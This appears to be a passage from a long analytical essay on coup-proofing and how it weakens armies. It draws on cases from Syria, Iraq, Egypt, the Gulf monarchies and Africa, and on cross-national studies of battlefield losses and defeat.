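Fear of a coup may not have been the only reason for keeping the tanks back. Quinlivan writes that the Syrians meant to use them to exploit a breakthrough, which is a normal use for strong armoured units. An Israeli veteran of the war, writing in Middle East Forum's *Assad's Army*, argues that the Syrian military fought well but lost because Israel's reserves arrived much faster than either side had expected, its tank crews were somewhat better and its air force controlled the skies. The T-62s might have made a difference in the first hours,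 before the Israeli reserves arrived, but this is speculation.

Syria's later allocation of tanks is better evidence for Quinlivan's argument. After wars with Israel in 1973 and 1982, Syria again sent new T-72s first to guard units near Damascus. The armoured units facing Israel received older T-62s that other formations no longer needed.

Rifaat al-Asad's Defense Companies were the force Syria had armed best to protect his brother, President Hafez al-Asad, with first claim on T-72 tanks and new surface-to-air missiles. In early 1984, Rifaat confronted Hafez, and the Defense Companies became a threat to the president. For about a month, units that could have been preparing for another war with Israel watched one another in the capital. Those on Hafez's side included part of the 3rd Armoured Division, which had a reputation as the regular army's "anti-coup" division. Communal ties had made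 the Defense Companies trustworthy, but they also helped to break the force up when the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave it.

Asad then reduced the core of the Defense Companies to an ordinary division on ordinary pay. He had to weaken Syria's best-armed force himself, after the country had spent years building it up.

### The collapse of 2024

In late November 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked Aleppo. The forces of Bashar al-Asad, Hafez's son and successor, greatly outnumbered them on paper, but within 11 days the rebels had taken Damascus and driven him out.

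Some researchers attribute the Syrian army's collapse at least partly to coup-proofing. Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, blames the intelligence services for the army's disintegration. *Assad's Army* argues that Bashar al-Assad took his father's preference for Alawite commanders to a dangerous extreme. Such preferences are a common weakness of armies that fight insurgents. The National Interest's *Why Armies Crumble* lists ethnic exclusion first among the recurring causes of collapse, because the excluded groups become resentful.

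However, coup-proofing alone cannot explain why Asad's army collapsed in 2024. The army was already heavily coup-proofed in early 2020, when it fought for eight days, largely without Russian fire support, against Turkish artillery and aircraft and rebel infantry. More than 400 soldiers died, but the army largely held its ground, according to Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, an analysis written during the 2024 offensive.

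Syria's allies were much weaker by then. Israel had killed nearly all of Hezbollah's top commanders and many senior Iranian officers in Syria. Russia had lost aircraft and experienced pilots in Ukraine, and its officers reportedly left the northwestern front altogether. Syrian units that had relied on Russian air strikes and advice for years suddenly had to defend themselves.

The army was also smaller and poorer. Trying to replace conscripts with volunteers, the government had discharged nearly 25,000 reservists between 2023 and May 2024 and allowed as many as 3,000 officers to leave. Inflation had reduced the value of soldiers' pay. On Facebook, soldiers complained that commanders stole their food and fuel allowances and took bribes for leave, which left front-line positions badly undermanned. Asad announced a 50 percent pay rise as the army was collapsing. Muhsen AlMustafa, a researcher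 on the Syrian military quoted in Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years*, saw this as only an attempt to raise morale.

Some of what happened around Aleppo still fits Talmadge's account of a coup-proofed army. Many captains stayed and tried to organise the defence of their positions, but no senior officer coordinated them, and the positions quickly fell. Fear of blame and arrest reportedly paralysed many commanders. The regime arrested one brigadier for withdrawing his brigade without permission. Within a week of the first attack, it also dismissed the head of the 25th Division, its main source of reinforcements.

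But the absence of Syria's senior officers from the front had another cause. Officers had earlier been willing to die with their men, whether or not they were chosen for loyalty, and nearly 800 senior officers died in combat between March 2011 and December 2013. In 2018 the Russians began to make commanders lead from the rear.

It is harder to explain why the most loyal and best-trained units did not defend Damascus. In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Sayigh (2024) argues that the senior command stopped trying to resist, perhaps because it realised that Asad could no longer obtain foreign money or military support. He also thinks Asad had broken an implicit pact with the Alawites. Tens of thousands of them had died defending him, but he had let their living standards collapse.

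Sayigh connects this to coup-proofing. Because the army recruited so heavily from one community, that community's poverty and disillusion spread to the army. Asad's informal networks also ran through the chain of command, so the army depended on him to hold it together and had little cohesion when he neglected to do so. Coup-proofing made the army fragile, but low pay, exhaustion and the loss of allies better explain why it collapsed in 2024 and not in 2020.

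The collapse also complicates two arguments about loyalty. Lutterbeck reports that during the 2011 uprisings, family, ethnic and religious ties bound armies to their rulers more strongly than material benefits or counterbalancing did. In Paine's model, officers who owe their posts to the ruler fight for him because they have the most to lose. Syria's army did fight in 2011, but thirteen years later the same ties were not enough to keep it fighting. A dependent officer has little reason to fight for a ruler who can no longer pay him and is likely to lose.

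Even so, the army did not stage a coup. Sayigh suggests that senior commanders may have told Asad to step down, but that they lacked the political independence to take power as the Egyptian army had in 2011.

### The Gulf monarchies

Saudi Arabia also has two armies. The regular army recruits heavily from the Hejaz, in the west, and is based mainly in military cities near the borders. The National Guard recruits from tribes in and around the central Nejd region that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. In the late 1990s the Guard had eight brigades and the army had nine. Unlike Syria and Iraq, Saudi Arabia routinely gives its front-line units the best equipment it has. A ruler can therefore keep a parallel military without delaying the modernisation of his regular army.

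Saudi Arabia's armed forces are weak despite their good equipment. One reason is that coup-proofing has limited training in the air force, where fuel restrictions reduce the range of practice flights. Zoltan Barany, a political scientist whose book on Gulf militaries draws on more than 150 interviews, gives further reasons in Democracy Paradox's *Zoltan Barany on the Ineffectiveness of the Gulf Militaries* (2021). He describes the Gulf militaries as the armies of ruling families rather than nations.

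Many young men from those families want to be pilots, and instructors cannot easily fail them. Barany estimates that 40 to 50 percent of trainees in the Gulf qualify, compared with 6 or 7 percent in Israel. These pilots can fly to a target, drop their bombs and return, but they struggle if a thunderstorm or other surprise forces them to improvise.

Gulf rulers can keep weak armies because foreign powers protect them. Saudi Arabia spent nearly 11 percent of its national income on its military in 2018, but Barany sees arms purchases largely as an insurance premium paid to the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwaiti and Saudi forces barely resisted, and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out the following year. In the worked model of the guardianship dilemma, a reliable protector reduces the outside threat, *t*, so the ruler chooses a less competent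 army. American and British officials have urged Gulf governments to buy air defences and night-vision equipment and to train their own maintenance crews, but these are less glamorous than fighter jets.

In March 2015, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) went to war in Yemen against the Houthis, a rebel movement that both governments regarded as backed by Iran. The Houthis had humiliated Saudi forces in a short war five years earlier. According to Barany, Mohammed bin Salman, then the Saudi defence minister, consulted almost nobody, set no clear objectives, and ignored American and British warnings that his army was not up to the task. Saudi Arabia relied on air power, but its pilots flew too high to bomb accurately. They hit hospitals marked with large red crosses, and supplies they dropped for their allies often ended up with the enemy.

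Coup-proofing accounts for only some of these failures. Kinship helps explain the poor pilots, and family rule explains why nobody could stop an inexperienced minister. But the Saudis were also fighting Houthi insurgents who knew the mountainous ground extremely well, and no air force has beaten an insurgency by itself.

The UAE did better, with about 3,500 troops in Yemen and another 3,000 supporting them from the air and sea. *Evolving UAE Military and Foreign Security Cooperation* (Dalton and Shah, 2021) credits this force with enabling the recovery of territory in the south and east, though it met resistance in the north. A review of Barany's book in *Middle East Quarterly* adds that Emirati forces successfully carried out combined arms operations, which a coup-proofed army should find especially hard. The review also criticises Barany for spending only about five pages each on how the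 Saudis and Emiratis fought.

The UAE is still a monarchy in which the ruling family controls the armed forces, but foreign help partly explains its military performance. Only about 1.2 million of its 9.9 million people are citizens. The government modelled its Presidential Guard on the US Marine Corps and took advice from serving and retired British and Australian officers, as well as retired American officers. About 1,600 South Korean and 400 French personnel reportedly trained its forces. In Yemen, the UAE says it supported some 90,000 local fighters, and it reportedly hired mercenaries.

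Foreign advisers and Yemeni militiamen have no obvious way to seize power in Abu Dhabi, so a ruler can let them become competent at less risk to himself. But they may leave or pursue their own aims. Dalton and Shah warn that without better strategic planning, the UAE risks relying on less professional and less integrated forces.

Fighting in Yemen may also have changed the Gulf armies. *Yemen's War Reshapes Arab Gulf Armies* (Ardemagni, 2017) argues that the war was turning the Emirati military, and to a lesser extent the Saudi one, from forces that mainly protected the regime into professional armies able to fight abroad. The UAE announced in February 2020 that it had completed its withdrawal from Yemen, and there is little evidence about how its ground forces would fight now. *How the Iran war broke the ambitions of Little Sparta*, a 2026 commentary by Spill, argues that the war with Iran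 exposed the limits of the UAE's reputation, but its argument concerns how far a small state can shape its surroundings rather than how well its soldiers fight.

### Is culture a better explanation?

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, offers a rival explanation for the weakness of Arab armies in *Armies of Sand* (2019), which compares fifteen Arab armies and air forces in wars since 1948 with the armed forces of six other countries, including Argentina, China and South Vietnam. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, he finds that political interference and economic underdevelopment did serious harm, but that patterns of behaviour derived from the dominant Arab culture did the most. These patterns include conformity and deference to authority, which discourage junior officers from acting without orders. This is a serious handicap in modern war, because no commander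 can direct a whole battle alone.

Barany's interviews give this some support. Instructors told him that direct criticism of a Gulf trainee amounts to humiliation, so pilots have difficulty learning from their mistakes. In *The Political Economy of Gulf Defense Establishments*, Barany includes social and cultural causes as well as political and economic ones.

Pollack also argues that coup-proofing is not the main problem. He finds that the Egyptian and Iraqi armies made only marginal gains when their rulers stopped interfering, though the gains should have been large if coup-proofing were mainly to blame, according to *Kenneth Pollack's New History of Arab Armies* in The National Interest. The review also notes that he says little about Iraq's defeats in 2003 and 2014. Talmadge disagrees about the Iraqi gains. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), she argues that Iraq's army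 could be quite effective late in its war with Iran, after Saddam had changed his view of the threats he faced.

Her broader objection is that culture changes slowly and is shared by a whole army, so it cannot easily explain why an army fights better in one war than in the next, or why its units perform differently in the same war. In 1991, some Iraqi units surrendered at once while others stood and fought. Argentina's army had nearly identical problems in 1982, although its culture was very different. Barany points out that Arab insurgents such as Hezbollah and the Houthis have fought well, and that the problems seem to start when a state takes charge.

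The UAE is also an awkward case for Pollack. In *"Little Sparta" and the Good Problem of Capable Allies* (2020), he and Joseph Rank describe it as a capable military partner. He could reply that culture makes good performance harder but not impossible, and that years of foreign training can overcome some habits.

Talmadge complains that much of the research on coup-proofing, including Quinlivan's, looks at Arab autocracies fighting richer democracies. When such an army loses, coup-proofing, culture and poverty could each explain the defeat, and they may reinforce one another. A colonel who waits for orders may have learned deference at school or seen a colleague punished for acting without permission. Armies whose rulers relaxed their controls offer a better test, because their soldiers' culture cannot have changed much in a few years.

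## What changed when Iraq and Egypt relaxed these measures?

Iraq and Egypt both fought better after changing how they ran their armies. Iraq's army fought badly against Iran for six years, but in 1988 it won five battles in three months. Egypt's army collapsed in Sinai in June 1967, but in October 1973 it crossed the Suez Canal under fire and held the far bank.

Comparing a country with itself before and after the change largely rules out culture and wealth as explanations for a sudden improvement. But an army's weapons, experience and enemies can change quickly, and these could also explain it. The Iraqi and Egyptian leaders also relaxed their controls after disasters, when they had reason to try other changes too. Each country changed promotion, training and command at roughly the same time, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

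### Iraq's army before the reforms

When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Saddam Hussein ran his army mainly to prevent coups and uprisings. According to Talmadge, he promoted some lieutenant colonels straight to major general and gave them divisions, although they had not held the usual posts in between. In a meeting recorded in 1980, a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed promotion to brigade commander only because he did not belong to the ruling Ba'th party. Saddam agreed to promote the man only after a long discussion of whether he could be trusted.

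Saddam also had a party militia, the Popular Army, whose 250,000 members usually received about two months' training. He commanded the militia and the Republican Guard separately from the regular army, and he and a few aides in Baghdad made most battlefield decisions. One of his generals later recalled that Saddam compared the army to "a pet tiger".

Iraq invaded with 2,750 tanks, while Iran had about 500 in working order. In some places the Iraqis outnumbered the defenders by six to one. Yet they needed four weeks to capture the city of Khorramshahr and suffered 8,000 casualties doing so. Their infantry had no training in street fighting, so the army had to rush a special forces brigade and a Republican Guard brigade through an improvised course. Tanks, infantry and artillery rarely supported one another, and the air force fought almost independently of the army. The invasion plan came from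 an exercise that British staff officers had organised in Baghdad in 1941.

Iraq's engineers did much better. They got an armoured division across the Karun river at night, and supplies generally reached the troops. Talmadge suggests that Saddam could let soldiers become good at building bridges and delivering fuel because these skills were less of a threat to him than the ability to manoeuvre tanks or co-ordinate air strikes. If culture or poverty had been the main problem, the engineers should have struggled too.

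Iran had recovered most of its territory by mid-1982. In March of that year, near Dezful, Saddam's ban on giving up ground made it hard for Iraqi units to react when the Iranians broke through and attacked their flanks. Iran took at least 15,000 prisoners. Two years later, Iranian troops built a 17-kilometre pontoon bridge through the marshes in southern Iraq, and Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop them. One history that Talmadge cites attributes this to coup-proofing. Saddam discouraged the army and air force from working together in case they plotted together, so reports from the ground reached the air force too late.

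After the defeats of 1982, Saddam promoted officers who had fought well, but he also reportedly had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. The army improved little. In February 1986, Iran surprised Popular Army troops and captured the Faw peninsula, which gave Iraq its access to the Gulf. Iraq counterattacked for weeks but failed to retake it, even with the Republican Guard taking part.

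In May 1986, Saddam seized the Iranian town of Mehran, hoping to exchange it for Faw. The general in command wanted to take the heights around the town, but Saddam refused because this would have required elite troops he was keeping to defend Baghdad. The Iranians then attacked from those heights. The general's request for air support had to go through Baghdad, and approval came only after his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled him and is believed to have had him executed.

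### What Saddam changed

Saddam began to relax his controls over the Guard in the second half of 1986. On 15 March 1987, with Iranian troops about 10 kilometres from Basra, he met his commanders in Baghdad for five hours and apparently decided to expand the Guard. His generals had argued that Iraq could not win by staying in fixed defences, and that the Guard could not attack successfully if Saddam controlled every move from his palace.

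They had to make such arguments carefully. In a recording from later that month, a commander says, "If you allow me sir, everything will be explained," while arguing that each battalion needs a month or six weeks of training.

The Guard had two brigades early in the war. By the end it had 28, according to Kenneth Pollack, or 25 by another count. Saddam's own tribe was too small to fill them. Quinlivan's estimate of its share of the population implies that it had about 2,400 men aged 20 to 39 in 1988, probably too few for even one brigade. So Saddam searched the rest of the army for its best officers and transferred them to the Guard. He also removed incompetent friends and relatives and gave the top post to an officer known for courage in battle. But most of the Guard's senior commanders were still Sunnis from around Tikrit, Saddam's home town.

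The new brigades practised attacks on full-size models of Iranian positions, first in small units and then with a whole corps. Some firing ranges operated day and night, and the training was so demanding that many officers no longer wanted to serve in the Guard. Five regular army divisions also received extra training. Saddam stopped constantly rotating officers, withdrew many of the political officers who had watched commanders, and allowed the army and air force to communicate more freely.

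But Saddam did not give up coup-proofing. He kept the Republican Guard separate from the regular army and created another parallel military, the Special Republican Guard, largely from the original Guard's soldiers. It stayed in Baghdad to protect him while the expanded Republican Guard fought Iran. That protection may have made it easier for him to accept a more competent army.

### The offensives of 1988

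The Guard had improved only partly by January 1987, when Iran attacked towards Basra. Its units held their ground after some regular infantry had broken. But when Iraq counterattacked, the infantry veered southwest, the tanks went southeast and the artillery failed to support either.

Iraq attacked Faw on 17 April 1988 and recaptured the peninsula in 35 hours, after failing to do so in weeks of fighting in 1986. Guard marines landed on the southern coast while other Guard units and part of the regular army attacked by land. Artillery shifted its fire when commanders at the front asked, and aircraft flew more than 300 missions to support the troops. The forces advancing from north and south met as planned.

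In four further attacks between May and July, Iraq drove the Iranians back from Basra, retook Mehran and the Majnoon Islands, and advanced 40 kilometres into Iran. Iraq often sent forces around both sides of the Iranians to surround them. Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

Pollack and Talmadge disagree about how good the Iraqis had become. Pollack describes the attacks as heavily scripted and attributes the improvement mainly to better staff planning, mostly limited to the Guard. In his view, junior officers never absorbed the ideas behind the moves they had rehearsed. Yet he acknowledges that the army performed better than it ever had. Talmadge accepts that the Iraqis fell short of the best American or Israeli divisions, but points out that the same army had failed at much simpler operations two years earlier. The evidence supports a real but limited improvement. Iraqi units could now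 work together in an attack they had practised, but they had little chance to show how they would cope with a strong, unexpected response.

### Why Saddam changed his mind

In her 2013 article, Talmadge argues that Saddam relaxed his controls because he had changed his view of the threats he faced. Early in the war he had good reason to fear enemies at home, having survived five assassination attempts in 1981 and two in 1982, all linked to Shia opponents. But by 1986 he seems to have decided that Iran was the greater danger. In the worked model of the guardianship dilemma, a greater outside threat likewise leads the ruler to choose a more competent army.

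The timing is harder to explain, because Iran had invaded Iraq and nearly taken Basra in 1982, and Saddam then faced a serious foreign threat for four years before he made major changes. Talmadge's argument therefore depends on what Saddam believed about the threat, and there is a risk of inferring his beliefs from the decisions they are supposed to explain. Recordings of his meetings reduce this risk, because they show him discussing with his officers the army's poor training and co-ordination well before he did much about either.

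His generals may also have forced the change. In April 1986, Hungary's embassy in Baghdad reported that military leaders were demanding a free hand and that many people were openly criticising Saddam's part in the loss of Faw. When a ruler is losing a war, the controls meant to prevent a coup may give his officers a reason to attempt one. If Saddam's commanders were angry enough, refusing them could have been riskier than giving them more freedom. The worked model leaves this out because it treats defeat and a coup as independent dangers.

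### Would Iraq have won anyway?

Iran was much weaker by 1988. It may have lost as many as 50,000 men in its offensives of late 1986 and early 1987, and far fewer Iranians were willing to serve afterwards. Its garrison at Faw had shrunk from about 30,000 to between 5,000 and 8,000, many of them older soldiers and volunteers, by the time about 100,000 Iraqis attacked. In several of the later battles, Iranian troops abandoned working equipment and fled. Even a mediocre army might have won some of these battles, so the speed of Iraq's victories is poor evidence of how much its army had improved. The co-ordination of its attacks is better evidence, though co-ordination is also easier against an enemy that barely resists.

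Equipment explains less of Iraq's improvement than better commanders and training do. Iraq had nearly five times as many tanks as Iran in 1984 and about six times as many in 1986, when it lost Faw. It received an estimated $25–35 billion in foreign military assistance between 1981 and 1983, years before its army improved much. The United States also supplied intelligence, but according to an internal US message from February 1986, the Iraqis were "unable or unwilling" to act on it. Better commanders and training probably allowed Iraq to use help that it had previously wasted.

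Chemical weapons are harder to rule out as a cause of the 1988 victories. Iraq had used them since 1983 without winning the war, so they cannot have been enough alone. But the March 1987 meeting that expanded the Guard apparently also led to greater use of chemical weapons. In 1988, Iraqi troops followed closely behind bombardments that included nerve gas, which the Iranians were poorly prepared for. The gas and the reforms probably made each other more effective, and the timing of the victories doesn't show how much each contributed.

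Years of fighting may also have shown Iraqi officers what they needed, but they could not act on it until Saddam let them. An article published by IDA, a US defence research institute, argues that the length and casualties of the Iran-Iraq War forced both countries to adapt. Yet Iran's regular forces performed worse as the war went on. They had benefited at first from their American training under the Shah, but the regime that replaced him in 1979 trusted its revolutionary forces more and kept them under a separate command. In August 1986, it removed the regular officer who had planned the capture of Faw.

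### The controls return

When the war ended, Saddam removed much of the Guard leadership that had won it. Generals with popular victories were now a danger to him, and he had less need of them because Iran was less of a threat. Talmadge sees the same link between perceived threats and military practices in Iraq's poor performance in 1991 and 2003.

These wars are a weaker test of her argument than the war with Iran, because Iraq faced a far stronger enemy. In 1991, a US-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its main ground attack. Iraq's 1988 army would almost certainly have lost too. Several Guard divisions were among the units that stood and fought, so the Guard may have kept some of its earlier advantage.

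Saddam's fear of his own forces had a clearer effect in 2003. He kept the Republican Guard outside Baghdad and trusted only the Special Republican Guard inside the city. As a result, his most capable large formations could not prepare to fight in the streets, where American aircraft and tanks would have had less advantage.

The United States then disbanded Saddam's army and built a new one, but Iraq's rulers still feared coups. Nouri al-Maliki, the elected prime minister from 2006 to 2014, set up an office that let him give orders to units without going through the defence ministry. He often put loyalty to him above ability when choosing senior commanders, and he appointed many of them on an acting basis, which avoided the need for parliament's approval.

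In June 2014, perhaps 1,500 fighters from the jihadist group Islamic State attacked Mosul, the largest city in northern Iraq. The government had far more soldiers and police there, even though many on its payroll did not exist or never turned up, and officers pocketed their wages. After the senior generals left, the remaining troops fled, and the city fell within days.

Maliki's appointments had weakened the army's leadership, but corruption and the hostility of many Sunni residents also contributed to the defeat. American troops, who had trained and supported the army, had left in 2011. Iraq's Counter-Terrorism Service, an American-trained force, reported directly to Maliki, but it selected and trained its soldiers carefully. It held together much better than the army and later led the fighting to recapture Mosul.

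### Egypt in 1967

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did not fully control his army in 1967. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, an old friend who had helped him take power, had run the army since 1953 and filled it with officers loyal to himself. Nasser tried to gain control of senior appointments in 1962 but backed down when Amer resisted. Promoting officers for loyalty therefore protected Amer as much as Nasser.

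Nasser started a crisis with Israel in May 1967 (Brooks 2008, *Shaping Strategy*). *An Autocracy at War* (Brooks 2006) attributes much of Egypt's poor performance in the war that June to the rivalry between its political and military leaders. Amer could resist reform, and Nasser could not get reliable advice about whether the army was ready to fight. Mohamed Fawzi, the army's chief of staff, had endorsed warnings in 1966 that Egypt's defences against Israel were deteriorating. He later found one of these reports in Amer's safe, according to *Reconstructing A Shattered Egyptian Army*, a review of his memoirs in the CIA's journal.

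Amer made things worse as war approached by putting a new headquarters above the one that already commanded the troops in Sinai and by repeatedly moving units. On 6 June, the second day of the war, he ordered a retreat and gave Fawzi 20 minutes to draft a plan. The retreat soon became a rout, although much of the army had not yet been defeated.

Fawzi had every reason to blame Amer, but Israeli air power also contributed to Egypt's defeat. Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the first morning, and its aircraft then attacked the retreating columns almost at will, so even a well-led army would have suffered badly.

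### Egypt in 1973

After the defeat, Nasser dismissed Amer, who died in custody that September, and removed hundreds of officers. Fawzi took command of the armed forces, increased training and brought the army more firmly under the president's control. Anwar Sadat succeeded Nasser in 1970 but still had to defeat several rivals. He arrested Fawzi in 1971 and dismissed the next war minister a year later for opposing his plan for a limited war.

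Brooks argues that Egypt fought better in 1973 because President Sadat now had more power than his generals. He could choose a modest aim, make them plan for it and replace those who refused. *The Fallacy of Democratic Victory*, a thesis that also compares these wars, likewise finds that leaders make better decisions when they are united and face a serious threat.

Unlike Saddam, who gave his generals more freedom, Nasser and Sadat first took power away from theirs. Once the army had no rival leader like Amer, a president could promote able officers with less fear that they would serve someone else. In the worked model, Saddam's reforms correspond mainly to a rise in the outside threat, *t*, while Egypt's correspond partly to a fall in the coup danger, *b*.

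Egyptian planners also knew that their junior officers were unlikely to improvise well, so they divided the canal crossing into small tasks and had each unit practise its own part repeatedly. Engineers used high-pressure pumps to wash gaps in the Israeli sand wall, while infantry crossed in boats with portable anti-tank missiles. The infantry could dig in and wait for Israeli tanks to attack instead of having to manoeuvre against them, while missile batteries west of the canal kept Israeli aircraft away.

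The crossing on 6 October went extremely well, and the Egyptians beat back the first Israeli counterattacks. Their plan worked because the Israelis did roughly what the planners expected. On 14 October, Sadat ordered an advance further into Sinai to help Syria, which was losing on its own front. Egyptian tanks moved beyond most of their missile cover, attacked in several places and suffered very heavy losses. The following night, Israeli troops began crossing the canal in the other direction, between two Egyptian armies. Egyptian commanders underestimated the crossing and responded slowly, and by the end of the war the Israelis had surrounded one of the armies.

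The Egyptian army's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 required engineers, infantry, artillery and air defences to work together on a strict timetable. That made it a complex operation, although Talmadge does not credit the army with complex operations. The army still could not change its plan quickly. A ruler can get some of the benefits of co-ordination by having his army rehearse a single operation, without giving field commanders the freedom that might worry him.

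Other changes helped Egypt. The Soviet Union had supplied the missiles and thousands of advisers, although Sadat sent most of the advisers home in 1972. Egypt had also drafted more men who were educated, and they learned to use complicated weapons more easily. The attack surprised Israel, which was confident after its victory in 1967. These advantages explain much of Egypt's success in the first few days. But the missiles could not have made up for a headquarters as chaotic as Amer's, and the army needed years of rehearsal to use them as it did.

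Even then, Sadat did not completely trust his generals. His war minister, Ahmad Ismail, and his chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, had been enemies for years. During the war, Shazly wanted to bring troops back across the canal to counter the Israeli crossing, but Sadat and Ismail refused. In December 1973, Sadat removed Shazly, a leading planner of Egypt's own crossing, and made him an ambassador.

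## How large is the cost across many wars, and who has avoided it?

Iraq and Egypt are only two cases, and researchers have studied their armies closely partly because those armies failed so badly. To find out how much coup-proofing usually weakens an army, political scientists have compared many wars. They mostly find that it does weaken armies, and some of their estimates are large. But they disagree about which measures cause the damage, and a few regimes have kept control of very good armies.

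### Losses in battle

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, compared battlefield loss ratios. They measured each country's coup-proofing relative to its opponent's, because a badly run army can still beat a worse one. The more a country coup-proofed by this measure, the worse it fought.

Their index of coup-proofing is the "effective number" of ground forces that could take part in fighting a coup. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of a country's ground troops that belong to each force, then

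*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

A country with one army scores 1, and a country with two equal forces scores 2. Saudi Arabia in the late 1990s, with nine army brigades and eight National Guard brigades, would score almost exactly 2 if all the brigades were the same size.

Researchers can calculate this index for many countries, but it measures only counterbalancing. A country whose ruler puts his cousins in charge of a single army scores 1, the same as a democracy with a professional army. Adding a separate guard with a tenth of the troops raises the score only to about 1.2, even if the guard has all the best tanks. The index also doesn't show why a country has several forces, and some have them for reasons unrelated to coups.

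### Victory and defeat

Other studies have used recent coups as a sign of bad relations between a government and its army. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, explain why this misleads. Neither the United States nor Iraq had experienced a recent coup when they fought each other in 1991, so a count of coups scores them the same. But American officers accepted civilian rule, while Saddam Hussein had removed any Iraqi officer who might have carried out a successful coup. Counting coups therefore groups the armies on the best terms with their governments with the most thoroughly coup-proofed ones, and any difference in how they fight tends to disappear from the average.

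Narang and Talmadge built a new data set instead. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, it covers countries that fought interstate wars over roughly a century and records the answers to thirteen questions about each. Some questions concern coups, but others cover whether an intelligence service watches the army, whether soldiers have recently put down dissent at home, and whether civilian leaders and officers have a regular forum for exchanging information.

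Militaries that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose wars as those that did not. Militaries with a large part in running the country lost at nearly three times the rate of others. Differences in wealth or type of government could explain some of this gap, but Narang and Talmadge found that these militaries were still substantially less likely to win after accounting for regime type and material strength.

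Chicago Policy Review also reports that the militaries that discriminated among their officers all lost their wars in under six months. That can hardly be a general rule, since Saddam's war with Iran lasted eight years and ended in a ceasefire.

Two of the thirteen factors asked about, ideological training and the presence of paramilitary forces or heavily armed police, had no significant effect on who won. The second result seems to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt's finding that armies fight worse when a country divides its ground forces, but both could be right. A divided army may lose more men and still win because it is larger, and there are so few interstate wars that a study of victory could easily miss a moderate effect. Asking whether paramilitary forces exist is also less precise than measuring their share of the troops.

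Hindsight may also bias this kind of data. Researchers judge from written histories whether an army chose its officers on merit, and historians look harder for favouritism in armies that lost.

### Far from the palace

An average across battles may also hide where the damage occurs. Government troops tend to fight worse farther from the capital, and *Capital gains* (*Conflict Management and Peace Science*, May 2026) examines how counterbalancing changes this tendency. Quinlivan's account of parallel militaries suggests that counterbalancing should make the decline steeper, because the best units stay near the ruler and weaker ones are left to garrison distant areas. But the rival forces are also most concentrated in the capital, so their failure to cooperate could do the most harm there.

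Evidence from African civil wars gives some support to the idea that the provinces suffer when rulers guard against coups. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that African states with more counterweights to the army were significantly more likely to experience civil conflict. He argues that rulers who fear coups knowingly accept this risk. A rebellion in a remote province may last for years without threatening the ruler, who could lose power to a coup overnight.

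Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, is an extreme example. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, recounts that Mobutu first tried to build a professional army by raising military spending and sending hundreds of officers to good Western academies. After his high command forced him to withdraw his choice of prime minister, Leonard Mulamba, he purged some of his ablest soldiers and multiplied special units with overlapping duties. Communication between the services became so poor that the air force accidentally bombed Zairean troops shortly before the first of two wars in the province of Shaba. Mobutu would not send his protective units beyond the capital for those wars, or later to stop the rebels who overthrew him.

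Neglecting a distant war can also cause the coup the ruler was trying to avoid. The Malian officers who overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in 2012 accused him of denying the army the means to fight rebels in the north. Powell (2017) notes that their coup grew out of Touré's attempt to calm a mutiny at an army base. The same study links coup-proofing to more civil war only where the risk of a coup is high, so the harm seems to depend on why a government takes these measures.

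### Which came first?

Regimes that coup-proof differ from other regimes in ways that could make them lose wars even without coup-proofing. Many are poor, have weak institutions and have recently survived a coup attempt. Defeat can also lead to coup-proofing, because officers humiliated in war may turn on the ruler, who then takes precautions against them. *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (2020), a doctoral dissertation, describes militarily weak states as caught in a cycle of coups and conflict. If that is right, coup-proofing and poor fighting power occur together partly because military weakness leads rulers to coup-proof.

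Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* tested one part of this cycle by comparing changes in counterbalancing in dictatorships after a failed coup with changes over the same period in dictatorships without one. Failed coups led to a moderate increase in counterbalancing. A regime with many rival forces is therefore more likely than others to have officers who recently tried to overthrow it, and that alone could damage its army.

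A similar problem appears in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which estimates a mathematical model of when coups happen and succeed. In the model, more coup-proofing goes with a weaker regime. It barely changes the number of coup attempts but makes each one more likely to succeed. The paper suggests that this is more plausibly because governments that are already vulnerable adopt such measures than because the measures weaken them.

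But Sudduth, in *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, argues that leaders become less likely to start coup-proofing as the danger of a coup rises. This makes sense if the measures can provoke officers, as De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, argues that counterbalancing does. The most heavily coup-proofed regimes would then be those whose rulers were once secure enough to act. Comparisons that ignore this could understate the cost, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

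Rulers' expectations about war can also distort estimates of the cost. A ruler who thinks that even a good army would lose to his neighbour gives up little by having a bad one, so he may coup-proof more heavily than others. When he loses, the coup-proofing will look more important than it was. Rulers can also avoid wars they expect to lose, and those wars never enter the data. Controlling for wealth and army size cannot fully solve either problem, but before-and-after comparisons, as in Iraq and Egypt, are less affected.

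### What weak armies lead rulers to do

A ruler who has weakened his army can still look for protection elsewhere. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue that coup-proofing makes extra spending on ordinary forces less effective. A ruler who has coup-proofed his army therefore has a stronger reason than other rulers to seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to find allies, when he faces a foreign threat. They find support for both predictions in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001.

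Iraq, with its chemical weapons, fits the pattern, while the Gulf monarchies instead relied on the United States. These substitutes appeal to a ruler who distrusts his officers because a small, closely watched unit can guard chemical shells, and a foreign ally's troops are unlikely to try to take power.

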